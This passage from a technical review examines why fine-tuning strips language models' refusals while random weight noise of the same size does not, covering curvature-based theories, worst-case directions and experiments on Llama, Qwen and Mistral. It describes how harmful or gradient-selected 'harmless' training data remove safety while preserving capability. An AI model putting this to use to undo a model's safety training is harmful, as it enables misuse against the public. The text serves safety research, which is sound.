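If noise resistance comes from spare capacity, longer training might use that capacity up. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue something close to this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They found that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, whether from noise or fine-tuning. After instruction tuning, OLMo-1B, a small open model, did over 2% worse on several benchmarks when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) instead of 2.3 trillion.

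Chen and colleagues, by contrast, saw basins widen as they pretrained a GPT-2 model. They regard the overtraining study as complementary to theirs, and the two results can indeed both be true, because sensitivity and width are different quantities. Suppose noise of scale σ raises a model's loss from L₀ to

L₀ + ½cσ²

where c is its average sensitivity. Let the basin end where the loss reaches 4.5. Its width is then √(2(4.5 − L₀)/c). With invented numbers and arbitrary units of noise:

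| Stage of pretraining | Loss without noise, L₀ | Sensitivity, c | Loss added at σ = 1 | Basin width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Middle | 3.0 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.22 |
| Late | 2.9 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.89 |

Sensitivity rises throughout training. The basin widens at first, because the model has improved so much that it can lose more performance, and narrows once further training brings little improvement. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had seen roughly 3,000 tokens per weight, so it may well have been in this last stage. The GPT-2 experiment may have stopped at an earlier stage.

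Growing weights could also make a basin appear wider when the noise is measured in absolute units. If training doubles a layer's typical weight from 0.02 to 0.04, noise of 0.004 falls from 20% of the typical weight to 10%. The weights in some layers of a GPT-2 model do grow during training, so part of the widening might disappear if the noise were measured relative to the size of the weights.

Neither result measures refusals, because the GPT-2 model came straight from pretraining and had not been trained to refuse, and the OLMo comparison used general benchmarks. The closest evidence on safety comes from Peng's scores for Llama 2 and Llama 3 under the same system prompt. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion, yet Llama 3 was safer on average under noise. Meta also changed its safety training between the two, so this comparison can't isolate the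 effect of pretraining, but it suggests that long pretraining probably doesn't always leave a model with fragile refusals.

### Which version of the claim holds?

| Model | Noise | What failed first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Random, in weights | Coding; safety lasted about as long as basic ability | Chen and colleagues |
| Mistral 8B | Random, in weights | Safety, before basic ability | Chen and colleagues |
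| Llama-2-7B-chat, one direction | Random, in weights | Refusal on one side, a simple sum on the other | Peng and colleagues |
| Several open-weight models | Random, in activations | Safety, before step-by-step reasoning | Shahani and colleagues |

If Chen's plots are right, then in at least two of these models safety is no more fragile than capability under random weight noise, and capability has a basin too. But in some models, such as Mistral's, some random weight changes remove refusals and leave basic ability in place. The evidence that safety fails before reasoning is stronger for activation noise than for weight noise.

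These results don't cover directions chosen to do harm. A model whose safety withstands random noise as well as its other skills do may still lose its safety before those skills during fine-tuning.

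## Why does fine-tuning leave the safe region when random noise of the same size does not?

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals by moving its weights much less far than random noise would need to, because training determines the direction of the move. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples and found that its weights moved about a tenth as far as they did under random noise that left the model's safety mostly intact. If refusals depend on a few steep directions in weight space, a random step barely moves the weights along them, while a training step of the same length can move them much further.

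### How much of a random step is steep?

Suppose a model's weights can move in n perpendicular directions, and its refusals change steeply along d of them and not at all along the rest. A random step puts an average of 1/n of its squared length into each direction, so the d steep directions together average d/n of it.

The formula that Springer and colleagues proved for small random steps covers any set of curvatures:

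expected loss ≈ (η² / 2n) · Tr(F)

Here η is the length of the step, and Tr(F), the trace of the Fisher information matrix, is the sum of all n curvatures. The loss is the drop in the average log-probability the model gives to the ideal replies for one skill, such as refusing. In the proof, the product of two different components of a random step averages to zero, so only the diagonal entries of F, which add up to Tr(F), affect the result.

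Now compare a random step with an aimed one. Let each steep direction have curvature λ. A random step of length η causes an expected loss of ½λη²d/n. A step of length s that lies entirely within the steep directions causes a loss of ½λs². The two losses are equal when

s = η √(d/n)

With d = 100 steep directions and n = 7 billion weights, only about one part in 70 million of a random step's squared length lies in the steep directions. A step aimed entirely along those directions does the same damage at about 1/8,400 of the length.

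A lucky draw is very unlikely to change this. Springer and colleagues also prove that the steep share of a random step is usually close to d/n. With d = 100, the chance that a random step has at least twice the average steep share is less than one in ten million.

In a real model the other directions are unlikely to be perfectly flat. Suppose the 100 steep directions each have a curvature of 100, and the remaining 7 billion each have a curvature of 0.00001. The steep directions add 10,000 to the trace and the nearly flat ones add 70,000, so most of the damage from random noise comes from directions that hardly matter individually. In general, a step along one direction does the same damage as a random step when its length, as a fraction of the random step's, is

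√(average curvature / curvature of that direction)

In this example the fraction is about 1/3,000. It comes from an approximation that holds only for small steps, so it can't predict where the edge of a basin lies.

### How many steep directions are there?

The advantage of aiming depends on d, which is hard to measure. The table assumes 7 billion weights and equal curvature in all the steep directions.

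| Number of steep directions, d | Length of an aimed step that does the same damage as a random step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/84,000 |
| 100 | 1/8,400 |
| 10,000 | 1/840 |
| 1 million | 1/84 |
| 210 million (3% of n) | 1/6 |

Springer and colleagues looked for steep directions by estimating F separately for each weight matrix, since F for a whole model would be far too large to compute. They calculated gradients, the slopes an optimizer uses in training, on 100 safe replies from BeaverTails, a collection of replies labeled for safety. They used a random projection to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers. In every layer, the resulting matrix had a few large eigenvalues, and the rest dropped off quickly.

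This fits the idea of a small d, but a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many steep directions the model has. The evidence for a small d is therefore how rapidly the eigenvalues fall within those 100. Repeating the calculation with 1,000 and 10,000 replies would show whether the number of large eigenvalues stops growing.

The paper's theoretical bound allows many more steep directions. It assumes that the gradients at a layer's output, computed on safety data, lie in a space of only r dimensions. For a square matrix with m rows, F then has at most r × m nonzero eigenvalues. With m = 4,096 and r = 10, at most 40,960 of the 16.8 million eigenvalues are nonzero. The bound therefore guarantees only that an aimed step within that matrix can be about 20 times shorter than a random one, not thousands of times.

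Springer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wei and colleagues. Changing a selected 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had little effect. Like Qi and colleagues' test, which added noise to 5% of the weights, this experiment shows that damage depends on which weights change. It doesn't give a value for d, because a single direction can involve millions of weights.

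### Why training finds harmful directions

When a model trains on a harmful example, the optimizer moves each weight in whichever direction makes the compliant reply more probable. Suppose the model has 7 billion weights, and moving any one of them by a small fixed amount changes the log-probability of compliance by one unit. If every weight moves in the direction that favors compliance, the effects add up to 7 billion units. If each weight moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel. The total is then typically about 84,000 units, the square root of 7 billion, and is as likely to favor refusal as compliance.

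The training step and the random step change every weight by the same amount, but the training step has 84,000 times the effect. The gap will be smaller for requests that are not in the training data, because a step that works for one harmful request only partly works for another. Even a much smaller gap would still leave training far more effective than noise.

Springer and colleagues use their theorem about random steps as a null model to predict what would happen if fine-tuning had no particular direction. In their analysis, if the first training gradient overlaps heavily with the steep directions, as one would expect when the training data directly contradict the model's refusals, the distance moved along those directions grows in proportion to training time. The loss grows with the square of that distance, so training for twice as long quadruples the increase in loss. If the overlap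 is small, the curvature of the training objective can still bend the path toward the steep directions later.

To test whether real updates overlap with the steep directions, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on seven datasets. They compressed each matrix's update u with the same random projection and calculated an overlap score, uᵀFu. Under full fine-tuning, updates from explicitly harmful examples, bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored higher than updates from ordinary mathematics problems or dialogue summaries. Under LoRA, the scores did not clearly separate the datasets. They suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which would make an F calculated from the original model less relevant.

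The overlap score depends on an update's length as well as its direction, so doubling the length quadruples the score. Six of the seven datasets had 100 examples, and the training settings were the same for each model and method, so those updates were probably of similar length. Dividing each score by the squared length of the update would remove the effect of length. A random update of the same length would also have been a useful baseline, because the theory predicts that it would score much lower.

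### The worst direction an optimizer can find

Chen and colleagues compared random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions at the same length. They gave each direction a squared length of n, the number of weights, which is the expected squared length of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Adding 0.003 times any of these directions therefore moves the weights as far as random noise with σ = 0.003.

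To find a worst-case direction δ, they solved

maximize L(θ + bδ), subject to ‖δ‖² = n

L is the loss, and b is a fixed number that sets how far along δ the loss is measured. Stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method, repeatedly adjusted δ to raise the loss at that point. Resetting the length of δ after every adjustment stopped the optimizer from increasing the damage simply by moving farther. The search presumably used a smooth measure of loss instead of pass-or-fail scores.

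For the same Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that have basins along random directions, the plots along the worst-case direction look like cliffs. Safety, mathematics, coding and basic ability had all fallen to their lowest scores at the smallest step tested, so the four curves overlap.

The search looked for damage on only one side of the original model, but the scores collapsed on both. If the loss simply sloped upward along δ, moving the opposite way would have reduced it. High curvature along δ would explain the collapse on both sides, because ½δᵀFδ is the same for δ and −δ.

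The edge of the safe region could lie anywhere between zero and the first tested point, so the plots can't confirm a ratio such as 1/8,400. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the interval that contains the edge would locate it with few tests. An even worse direction could also exist, since gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the worst one.

An attacker needs a direction that removes the model's refusals without destroying the abilities it needs to answer harmful requests. The attacker can look for one by training the model to give good answers to such requests.

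### Three directions from actual fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues expected fine-tuning directions to fall between the random and worst-case ones. They tested three fine-tuning directions on the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B. For each, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned weights, rescaled the difference to the standard length, and plotted the four abilities along that direction.

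| Their label | Training | Landscape in the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Alibaba's official long-context version, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | Similar to a random direction, with safety preserved inside the basin |
| Normal | One pass through Alpaca | Narrower and sharper |
| Adversarial | Ten steps on AdvBench | Rapid collapse |

They call fine-tuning "benign" only when its data resemble the model's original training data. Most researchers would also call Alpaca benign, because it contains ordinary instructions. The long-context model is an easy case for preserving safety, since Alibaba presumably trained it to refuse harmful requests. Its direction is weak evidence of what happens when a user fine-tunes a model without any safety examples.

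Versions of the study differ on what adversarial fine-tuning does. In the 2025 version, the model loses all its abilities and replies only with phrases such as "Sure, here is". The 2026 version reports that safety collapses while the model's other abilities survive, although its introduction still repeats the older claim.

Rescaling the update may account for part of this difference. In the 2025 version, the AdvBench update was as long as random noise with σ of about 0.0003, but the plot extends to 0.03, where the update is about 90 times its actual size. When Hu and colleagues doubled Gemma-3-12B's alignment change, the model could barely follow instructions, so enlarging an update 90-fold could well destroy abilities that the fine-tuned model still has. AdvBench also pairs its requests with the opening words of compliant replies, which would explain why a model with the enlarged update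 produces only those words.

### How long are real fine-tuning updates?

Chen and colleagues also measured the updates at their actual length. For comparison, they took the length of random noise with σ = 0.003 as the basin's radius:

0.003 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 251

They chose this noise scale because Qwen2.5-7B's average safety score under such noise was at least 0.9 out of 1, with 99% confidence. The table gives distances from the 2025 version.

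| Move from Qwen2.5-7B's instruct version | Length | Percentage of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| To its base model | 26.0 | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench, learning rate 0.00005 | 26.9 | 11% |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00002 | 37.9 | 15% |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00005 | 100.9 | 40% |
| To the long-context version | 152.1 | 61% |
| To Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,820.8 | 725% |

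The learning rate sets the size of each training step. On the same dataset, the higher rate moved the model almost three times as far.

The first row shows that the base model, which had no safety training and never learned to refuse, lies only a tenth of the radius away from the aligned model. The ball of radius 251 around the aligned model, which appears safe under random noise, must therefore have unsafe parts that random steps almost never reach.

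The table also shows that a longer update does not always do more damage to safety. The move to the long-context version is more than five times as long as the AdvBench update, but its direction preserves safety while the AdvBench direction does not. Chen and colleagues cite the measurements to support their view that benign fine-tuning inside the basin preserves earlier abilities. That may be true for their narrow meaning of "benign", but we can't infer that an update is safe because it is short without also checking its direction.

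The researchers state in their table's caption that fine-tuning always stays within the basin, but two of the listed distances exceed the basin's radius of 251. One is the distance to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they treat as a separately pretrained model included for reference. The other is the distance of 359 from that mathematics model to a version that DeepSeek fine-tuned. The researchers used the same radius for this pair, even though they had measured the radius on the ordinary Qwen model.

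The radius is also uncertain, because the study's results for Qwen's safety place the edge at noise scales from 0.001 to 0.01, or radii from 84 to 837. The base model and the AdvBench update are inside even the smallest radius, while the long-context version is outside it.

The 2026 version lists much shorter updates, 0.071 for AdvBench and 0.25 and 3.14 for two Alpaca runs, with the same radius of about 251. A rough calculation makes the older AdvBench length, 26.9, easier to explain. With AdamW, a training step usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate, so ten steps at a rate of 0.00005 can move each weight by up to about 0.0005 and the whole model by up to about 42. The older length is within that limit, but a length of 0.071 would suggest a much lower learning rate, a different optimizer or far fewer trainable weights.

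Both figures put the harmful update well inside the random radius, but they differ in how closely the update must align with the steep directions. An update k times shorter than the radius does the same damage as noise at the radius if the share of its squared length in the steep directions is k² times a random step's share. Suppose there are 100 steep directions. At the older measurement's length of 26.9, k² is about 87, and the update would need only one part in 800,000 of its squared length in those directions. At the newer measurement's length of 0.071, it would need about 18%.

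### Following a model out of the basin

Peng and colleagues plotted how a model's weights move during harmful fine-tuning. They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples and saved a copy after each of five epochs, or passes through the data. They kept the aligned model's system prompt so that a change of prompt could not cause the loss of safety.

To draw the path, they needed an axis that the model actually moves along. A random axis would capture almost none of the distance traveled, so the aligned model and the five saved copies would appear as a single dot. Principal component analysis (PCA) could find the axes along which the copies differ most, but Peng and colleagues judged it too expensive with existing software because each copy has about 7 billion weights. They used the straight line from the aligned model, θ₀, to the final model, θ₅. The position of the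 copy from epoch k along this line is

t_k = (θ_k − θ₀) · (θ₅ − θ₀) / ‖θ₅ − θ₀‖²

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The aligned model is at t = 0 and the final model is at t = 1. On the published safety surface, each epoch of fine-tuning moves the model farther from its starting point, and after the last one the model is outside the basin, where the attack success rate (ASR) is high.

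The start and end of this path are exact, but the points between them are projections. A copy saved mid-training may lie well off the plotted surface, and in that case the ASR at its marker was measured on a different model. A path that swung sideways and came back would also look straight. The plot therefore shows that harmful fine-tuning ends outside the basin, but not exactly when the model crosses the edge. Testing each saved copy directly would show when it crosses.

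PCA would also take less computation than it seems. With the aligned model as the origin, the path consists of five displacements, and their principal axes depend only on the 15 distinct dot products among them. These can be computed one layer at a time, without building a matrix with billions of rows and columns. The result would show how much of the path lies off the straight line.

The surface's second axis is set by another copy of the model, which Peng and colleagues trained on the same 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones. This copy stayed inside the basin. It trained on twice as many examples as the unsafe copy, for ten epochs instead of five, so it processed four times as many examples in total and may well have moved at least as far. Comparing how far the two copies moved would test whether the safe examples kept the model from moving as far or turned it in a different direction.

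## Can harmless fine-tuning drift towards unsafe weights?

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can do similar damage to a model's safety as fine-tuning on harmful examples, even though ordinary instructions don't directly train the model to comply with harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, and its attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

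It is puzzling that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals if they depend on a few steep directions in weight space. Learning to summarize a dialogue should have little to do with those directions, so the training gradient should be nearly perpendicular to them and barely affect safety. In February 2026, Springer and colleagues at Princeton argued that a training path can start perpendicular to the steep directions and still bend toward them because of the curvature of the fine-tuning error.

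### The Alignment Instability Condition

The theory applies when a model and a training task meet three conditions, which Springer and colleagues call the Alignment Instability Condition. In the formulas, g is the gradient of the fine-tuning error at the aligned model, and H is the matrix of that error's second derivatives. F is the Fisher information matrix for one skill, such as refusing, and P projects a vector onto the d steepest directions of F.

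| Condition | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank sensitivity | A few directions hold nearly all the curvature | d eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and the rest add up to at most ε |
| Initial orthogonality | Training starts out almost perpendicular to those directions | ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε |
| Curvature coupling | The path bends toward them | ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ |

The product Hg describes how the gradient g changes as the model moves along g. F^½ multiplies each component of Hg by the square root of the curvature in that component's direction, so γ (gamma) measures the bending by how much it damages the skill.

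### Why the loss grows as the fourth power of time

Springer and colleagues model training as gradient flow, in which the weights slide continuously downhill. At a small, constant learning rate, training time t is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For short times, the displacement is

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

This has the same form as the school formula for distance under constant acceleration, with −g as the starting velocity and Hg as the acceleration. If the velocity has no steep part, the model's movement along the steep directions comes from the acceleration and grows as t². The safety loss is half the squared, curvature-weighted distance along those directions, so it grows as t⁴:

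loss ≈ ½ (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

The published corollary also multiplies this by λ. But γ already includes the curvature, and the proof in the appendix ends without the extra factor.

An example with two weights shows how the bend arises. Let x matter only for the new task and y only for refusing, with a safety curvature of 100 along y and none along x. Let the fine-tuning error be

−x + 0.1xy

At the start, x and y are both zero and the error slopes only along x, so training raises x and leaves y alone. Once x is above zero, lowering y also reduces the error, so training starts to lower y as well. After time t, x is about t, y is about −0.05t², and the safety loss is 0.125t⁴. If the gradient had pointed partly along y from the start, moving y by 0.05 per unit of time, the safety loss would have been 0.125t².

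| Training time | Safety loss on the bending path | Safety loss on the direct path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16 on the bending path and by 4 on the direct one. Before t = 1, however, the bending path does less damage, so its fourth-power growth should produce a slow decline at first and then a rapid one. Springer and colleagues offer this pattern as an explanation for sudden safety failures. They cite work in which refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps, but a failure that early fits the direct path at least as well.

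### Gaps in the proof

The theorem gives a useful lower bound on the loss only for times that are short but not too short. The gradient may have a small steep part, of size up to ε, so the bound on the drift subtracts a term proportional to t. With γ = 1, a top curvature of 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is ½t² − 0.1t, minus a multiple of t³. The first two terms add up to more than zero only after t = 0.2, and the t³ term makes the bound of little use for long training runs.

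The step from drift to loss has a more serious problem, because it relies on a quadratic approximation to the safety loss whose error can grow as the cube of the distance moved. That distance is proportional to t, so the final bound is γ²t⁴/8 minus some multiple of t³. At t = 0.01, t⁴ is only a hundredth of t³. For short enough times the lower bound is therefore negative and doesn't guarantee that the safety loss rises at all.

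A model can in fact meet all three conditions and lose almost no safety. In the two-weight example, suppose that the safety loss is

½ · 100 (y + 0.05x²)²

This loss has the same curvature at the starting point as before, so the three conditions hold with the same values. But the floor of the valley of safe weights now bends along y = −0.05x², and the training path follows almost exactly the same curve, so the loss at t = 2 is about 0.0002 instead of 2.

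An appendix to the paper does allow the steep directions to rotate as the model moves. The result then requires γ to be larger than ρ (rho), a constant that reflects how fast they rotate, but the inequality in the appendix needs γ to be more than twice ρ. The bending valley doesn't meet this condition, so a condition of this kind could probably repair the theorem. But the main text describes rotation as adding only constant factors and lower-order corrections, whereas the rotation term grows as t², as fast as the drift.

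The proof also assumes that the aligned model already gives exactly the ideal probabilities to its replies, so the safety loss has no slope at the start. A weaker assumption in an appendix still rules out any direction in which a small move would improve safety. Real models are not trained that well, and if some slope remains, moving along it changes safety in proportion to t. For short times, this change is larger than those proportional to t² and t⁴.

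Gradient flow simplifies how developers train models. AdamW moves each weight by a similar amount whatever the size of its gradient, so it can turn a gradient perpendicular to a steep direction into a step that is not. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1) and the steep direction is (1, −3), which is perpendicular to it. AdamW's first step changes both weights about equally, so it lies along the line through (1, 1). The cosine of the angle between that line and the steep direction is about 0.45, so the model moves partly along the steep direction from the first step, even without curvature.

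Springer and colleagues call safety degradation "structurally inevitable" under the three conditions. That would make it inevitable only for tasks with enough curvature coupling, and the bending valley shows that even then a further condition must hold. A later abstract appears to describe the same theory more cautiously, calling the conditions "sufficient to guarantee degradation". This abstract is on a June 2026 listing for *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026). The title concerns a different subject, but all four listed authors worked on the Princeton paper.

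### What the Princeton experiments tested

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the instruct versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Three were ordinary: dialogue summaries from SamSum, 100 random Alpaca instructions and 100 random GSM8K problems. Three looked harmless but came from research on breaking models' safety: the Alpaca Top 100, which other researchers had selected by gradient matching, 100 examples of risky financial advice, and 100 examples of bad medical advice. The seventh, Pure Bad, paired 100 harmful requests with compliant answers.

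Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each model's replies to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random 100 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
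| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. In Llama, however, the harmfulness score was 1.11 before LoRA training on SamSum or GSM8K and 1.10 after. So harmless fine-tuning can leave safety intact, at least on this test and with this amount of training. But in Qwen, training on 100 school mathematics problems damaged safety nearly as much as training on 100 pieces of risky financial advice.

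To predict the damage, they used the Overlap Score, uᵀFu, where u is the change to a weight matrix after random projection and F is the Fisher matrix in the same compressed form. This is the quadratic approximation to the safety loss without the factor of ½. *The Geometry of Forgetting*, by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, uses the same quadratic form to define a region of safe updates, an ellipsoid that is narrow in directions where the safety loss is steep and long where it is flat.

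Under full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score separated the harmful datasets from the ordinary ones, except for Alpaca Top 100. This dataset made Llama about as harmful as the bad medical advice did, but its score was close to those of the ordinary datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection was too noisy or that Alpaca's instructions are too varied.

This exception matters because the theory is meant to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data breaks a model's safety. The financial and medical datasets consist of bad advice, so it would not be surprising if training on them directly counteracted the model's safety training. But the score failed to predict the damage from Alpaca Top 100, which comes from a general instruction dataset.

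Springer and colleagues suggest another reason the score fails under LoRA, besides the new dominant directions. LoRA's restricted updates may strengthen the curvature coupling, which the score doesn't measure.

Even where the score works, it can't show whether a path curved, because it uses only the difference between the starting and final weights. The experiments therefore support the idea that damage depends on movement along steep directions, but they don't test initial orthogonality or curvature coupling.

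The steep directions may also not be specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the weight changes from mathematics training, harmful training and safety training. If safety had its own region of weight space, the harmful and safety changes should have overlapped most, since both affect refusals. That pair never had the highest overlap and sometimes had the lowest. If the directions that matter for refusing also matter for other skills, training on a useful task is less likely to start out perpendicular to them.

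### Has anyone tested the fourth power?

No published experiment appears to have measured safety loss against training time. Springer and colleagues tested their models only before and after training. Guo and colleagues varied the amount of training data, but even their smallest run was too long to show how the loss develops. That run used 100 examples, five epochs and a batch size of 20, which makes 25 updates, and it left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an ASR of 75.4%. Training on 5,000 examples took 1,250 updates and left the model with a slightly lower ASR of 71.2%.

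A researcher could test this directly with little compute by saving the model after each of the first 25 updates, measuring the average log-probability of a fixed set of refusals, and plotting its fall against training time on logarithmic axes. A slope near 4 would support the bending path, a slope near 2 would support the direct path, and a slope near 1 would mean that the model was not at its safest when training began. ASR would be a poor measure here because it can stay at zero while the probabilities change.

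The coupling γ may also be easier to estimate than Springer and colleagues suggest. They recommend estimating it before training, but elsewhere describe the second-order calculation as computationally prohibitive. Storing the whole of H is out of the question for a language model. But γ needs only the single vector Hg, and two gradients are enough to approximate it:

Hg ≈ (g(θ + hg) − g(θ)) / h

Here h is very small. The random projection from the Overlap Score could then compress this vector and give a rough value of γ for each matrix.

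An experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closest to testing initial orthogonality. They ranked Alpaca examples by how similar their gradients were to the gradient from harmful data, then trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 least similar examples. The attack success rate still rose to between 53% and 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With a second ranking method, it rose to between 62% and 71%, and for one model the examples ranked as safer raised it more than random ones did.

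Avoiding one harmful gradient therefore isn't enough to preserve safety, as the theory would predict. But even the least similar examples in a dataset may have gradients that point partly in a steep direction, which would damage safety without any bending.

### Explanations that don't need the path to bend

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a change in safety that is proportional to the size of the training step, rather than to a higher power of time. For one prompt and a one-word reply, their result simplifies to

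change in p ≈ η p(1 − p) (rebound + drive)

where p is the probability of refusing and η is now the learning rate. The drive depends on whether the training replies look more like refusals or more like compliant answers. The rebound comes from the model's own predictions. A step of supervised fine-tuning raises the words in the training data and lowers the words that the model currently favors. If the model favors refusals, and these nearly all start the same way, the step lowers them most.

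In the simplest version of the theory, the rebound is

−p Σa² + (1 − p) Σb²

where a and b are the probabilities of each opening word among refusals and among compliant replies. Suppose that refusals use two openings equally often and compliant replies use 20. The sums of squares are then 0.5 and 0.05. At p = 0.9 the rebound is −0.445, so the model is pushed away from refusing before the training data's own pull is counted. Huang and colleagues report results consistent with this when they varied the diversity of the training data.

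The factor p(1 − p) can also produce a sudden failure. If the combined force stays constant, a model that refuses 99% of the time at first will refuse 97%, 93%, 83%, 64%, 40% and 20% of the time at equal intervals after that. A slow start followed by a collapse is therefore not specifically evidence for the fourth power.

The two theories agree when p is exactly 1. This factor is then zero and the first-order change disappears, which matches the Princeton assumption of a perfectly aligned model. At p = 0.99 the change is small but not zero. Huang and colleagues make their own assumption, that training on one prompt affects the replies to others in roughly the same relative pattern throughout fine-tuning.

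Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues also explain unwanted side effects through overlap. For a least-squares training objective, they prove a lower bound on how much fine-tuning on a few examples changes other behavior. The bound depends on how far the examples and the other behavior share the same directions of change. For example, if a model's output is a weighted sum of two inputs, training on the input (1, 0) until the output rises by 1 also raises the output for (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6, with no curvature involved.

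*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (June 2026) provides some evidence that the drift starts early. The paper compares how a model's internal activations changed during further training with a direction pointing back toward an earlier stage of training. The cosine between the two was already 0.43 after one update and rose to 0.65 by the twentieth. Blocking movement along that direction reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%.

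A cosine of 0.43 after a single update is hard to reconcile with a nearly perpendicular start, though the later rise could come from the path bending. But these measurements don't rule out the Princeton theory, because they are of activations, and the measured direction may differ from the steep directions of F.

### Does safety training make a model flatter?

Guo and colleagues also use curvature to explain why refusals are fragile, but their measurements seem to contradict the idea that an aligned model sits on a sharp ridge. They gave the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. The four resulting models had an attack success rate of 0% on HEx-PHI. They then fine-tuned these models on ordinary instructions.

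Curvature was measured as sharpness, which for each weight matrix is the largest eigenvalue of a Fisher matrix built from gradients of the log-probability of a reference reply. The gradients came from 100 harmful requests with refusals as the replies, and from 100 questions from SciQ, a science quiz. The extra safety training reduced the sharpness for refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it again, but only in layers near the output.

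| Measurement | Refusals | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of curvature in the steepest direction, before extra safety training | 49% | 27% |
| The same share in the second-to-last layer | 72% | 22% |
| Sharpness of the last layer after Alpaca training, relative to before it | 11.2 times | 1.2 times |

The last row refers to the down-projection, the final matrix in a layer's feed-forward block. In the middle layers, sharpness for refusals kept falling. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that the last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal, which they call a failure of routing.

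To test the idea, researchers measured the model's leaning toward refusal or compliance at each layer. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose through the later layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. The researchers then copied the safe model's last-layer activations into the fine-tuned model at the position where the reply begins. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing.

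The 96.9% figure is weaker evidence for a fault in the last layer than it appears. After that layer, the model only rescales the activations and converts them into word probabilities. Copying these activations therefore copies nearly everything that determines the next word, wherever in the network the damage occurred. Swapping only the last layer's weights, or only what that layer adds to the activations, would better test whether the fault lies there.

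Safety was easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought ASR back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. Starting every reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training, without changing any weights. That fits a routing failure, but a reply that starts with an apology also naturally continues as a refusal. If the apology made the model refuse harmless requests too, the drop in ASR would not show that the model had recognized anything as harmful.

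Guo and colleagues also tried two gentler fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ASAM. ASAM looks for weights whose error stays low even after a small damaging change. The table shows results for the same Llama model, which started with an ASR of 0% and an MMLU score of 63.1%.

| Method | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
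| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 53.2% | 35.8% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

They attribute the protection to lower sharpness near the output, but give no curvature measurements for models trained with LoRA or ASAM. LoRA may have helped simply by changing the model less.

They also describe the loss of general ability as mild, which is hard to accept for Llama. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples removed about two fifths of Llama's margin over that score, and 5,000 examples removed nearly all of it. Some of its loss of safety may come from the same general damage. Qwen is a clearer case of safety failing before general ability. With the same amount of safety training, its ASR rose from 0% to 67.5% after 100 examples, while its MMLU score fell only from 73.7% to 68.7%.

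### Can an aligned model be both flat and sharp?

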